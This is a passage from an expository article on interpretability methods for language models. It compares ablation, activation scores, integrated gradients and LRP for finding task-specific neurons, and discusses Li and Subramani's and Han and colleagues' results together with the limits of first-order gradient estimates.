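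The effects of ablation varied by domain. The table shows the average loss of accuracy when Han and colleagues ablated the neurons for one task and tested the model on another.

| Ablated neurons | Other tasks in the same domain | Tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

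Differences in vocabulary could also explain the separation between kinds of reasoning, since problems about physics mention objects and problems about social life mention feelings. Han and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating the analysis on GPT-2, which performs no better than chance on the reasoning tasks. GPT-2's neurons separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning from one another. This result supports their view that the separation depends on being able to solve the problems, but GPT-2 is also much smaller than the other models and may represent vocabulary less finely.

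They also cite a study by AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) that used a method from neuroscience to locate language neurons by contrasting the model's responses to two kinds of input. Those neurons had a causal role in language tasks, but the results for reasoning were mixed. This fits the possibility that activity is a better guide to which neurons matter for language than for reasoning, where the computation may depend on small differences between similar problems.

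In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) examined how consistent such selections are within a task and how specific they are to it. They studied five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, choosing the right name to complete a sentence, a multiple-choice test about colours, and the easy and hard versions of a school science test. They selected the top 10% of units for each of 1,000 examples and kept those that appeared in at least half of the examples. They did this separately for individual neurons and for larger components (attention heads and whole MLP blocks). They then zeroed the selected units and measured accuracy on 200 new examples.

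| Units | Share of each example's set that recurs | Extra accuracy lost on own task |
|---|---|---|
| Components | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

The last column is the loss on a task from ablating its own set, minus the average loss on that task from ablating the other tasks' sets. These results use a form of integrated gradients. A second attribution method, based on LRP, gave 78.4% and 5.4 points for components, and 4.5% and 26.8 points for neurons.

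Neurons were therefore much more specific than components, but few of them recurred from one example to the next. The models have between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons, so 3.9% of a typical example's set is roughly 900 to 1,400 neurons. This is still far above chance, because a neuron that appeared in a random 10% of examples would almost never appear in half of 1,000 examples. But a task's set describes only a small part of what the model uses on any one problem. An average over prompts has a similar limitation, since it favours neurons that contribute to most examples over those that are crucial to a few. The specificity also wasn't universal, since zeroing the neurons for the name-completion task left accuracy on that task unchanged.

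Li and Subramani then tested whether components that appeared in only one of two tasks' sets were specific to that task. They used only components that appeared in every example's set. These exclusive components were mostly not specific, since removing them harmed other tasks about as much as the task they came from, or more. Addition was the exception, losing 95% of its accuracy when its exclusive components were removed, while the other tasks lost 25%. Li and Subramani suggest that the exclusive components are either noise in the attribution or relevant to the task but not enough to support it.

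The cut-off may contribute too. If a component scores 0.51 on one task and 0.49 on another, a cut-off of 0.50 classifies it as exclusive to the first, though it matters almost equally to both. The same problem can arise with the activation method when researchers select neurons for each task and then remove the ones that tasks share. But this part of the study didn't cover individual neurons. One MLP block in Llama-3.2-3B contains 8,192 neurons, so a block could easily be useful to every task even if some of its neurons were not.

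### Errors in the gradient estimates

Once training has reached a minimum, the first-order estimate wrongly implies that removing any neuron would leave the average training loss unchanged. As the previous section showed, slightly amplifying or weakening a neuron at a minimum doesn't change this loss, so the average of a · ∂L/∂a over the training data is zero for every neuron.

The estimate fails because zeroing a neuron is not a small change. Suppose the loss is (a − 2)² / 2, where a is the neuron's activation, and training has brought a to 2. The gradient is zero, yet setting a to zero raises the loss by 2. Taking the absolute value on each token before averaging, as Wu and colleagues do, stops positive and negative values from cancelling. But the result measures how strongly the neuron affects individual predictions, not how much removing it raises the average loss.

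The first-order estimate can also miss redundant neurons. For example, three neurons might each respond to digits with an activation of 1, where the model needs a total of at least 1 to read a number correctly. The loss is 1 minus the total if the total is below 1, and zero otherwise. At the actual total of 3, a small change doesn't affect the loss, so all three neurons have zero gradients and zero scores, even though removing all three raises the loss to 1. A ranking by activation would find these neurons.

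Integrated gradients handles this case by scaling the three activations together from zero to their actual values. The gradient is −1 for the first third of the path and zero after that, so it averages −1/3. Each neuron gets a score of 1/3, and the three scores add up to the true loss of 1. The method requires several backward passes instead of one, and the result depends on the chosen starting point and path.

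Different attribution methods often select different units. Li and Subramani found that the neuron sets from their two methods had an average Jaccard overlap of only 16% for the same task. In their refusal experiment, Eswar and colleagues found that the top 1% of units by integrated gradients and by LRP overlapped by only 3% to 6%, although zeroing either set made the models refuse more often. They conclude that many different sets can produce the same behaviour. Attribution may therefore find a set of neurons that is enough to change a behaviour, but that set may not include every neuron involved, and other sets may work too.

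### Activation as a first filter

Activation scores are easier to compute because they require only forward passes, while LRP requires a backward pass and the audit's version of integrated gradients requires 16. Backward passes also use more memory. Wu and colleagues ran out of memory on models with 14 billion parameters or more until they stopped storing gradients for the weights.

An activation score doesn't need a correct answer either. This helps with open-ended tasks such as conversation, where there may be no single correct answer and pairs like those of Han and colleagues are hard to construct. The advantage is smaller when the prompts are ordinary text, because the next token serves as the answer and one can calculate a gradient without labels.

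There is also a mathematical reason to use activation as a filter, provided one includes the output weights. A cosine can't exceed 1, so

|a · ∂L/∂a| ≤ |a| × ‖d‖ × ‖∂L/∂r‖

Within one layer and on one token, the product |a|‖d‖ therefore limits a neuron's first-order effect, so a neuron with a low product can't have a large one. A high product doesn't guarantee a large effect, and most neurons fall far below the limit because their cosines are far below 1. For example, a neuron with a product of 1 and a cosine of 0.2 has more effect than one with a product of 10 and a cosine of 0.01. The final factor also varies between layers and tasks, so it is safer to filter each layer separately and to keep many more neurons than the final set will contain.

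Activation scores are often good enough for pruning, which aims to remove neurons with little loss and can tolerate some errors. Siam and colleagues did less damage by deleting the lowest-scoring neurons than by deleting random ones, although they standardised the score, which avoided the rescaling problem. Activation can shortlist neurons that a task might need, but it can't establish that the task needs them.

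Ablating each neuron of Llama-2-7b separately on 100 prompts would take about 35 million forward passes. Shortlisting the top 1% reduces this to about 352,000, and a gradient-based score could shorten the list further. Testing neurons one at a time would still miss redundant ones, like the three digit neurons, so it helps to ablate groups as well.

Testing some of the rejected neurons is also useful for estimating how many important ones the filter missed. If a researcher ablates 300 of them at random, one at a time, and none matters, then with 95% confidence at most about 1% of the rejected neurons matter individually. In Llama-2-7b that could still be about 3,500 neurons, as many as the shortlist contains.
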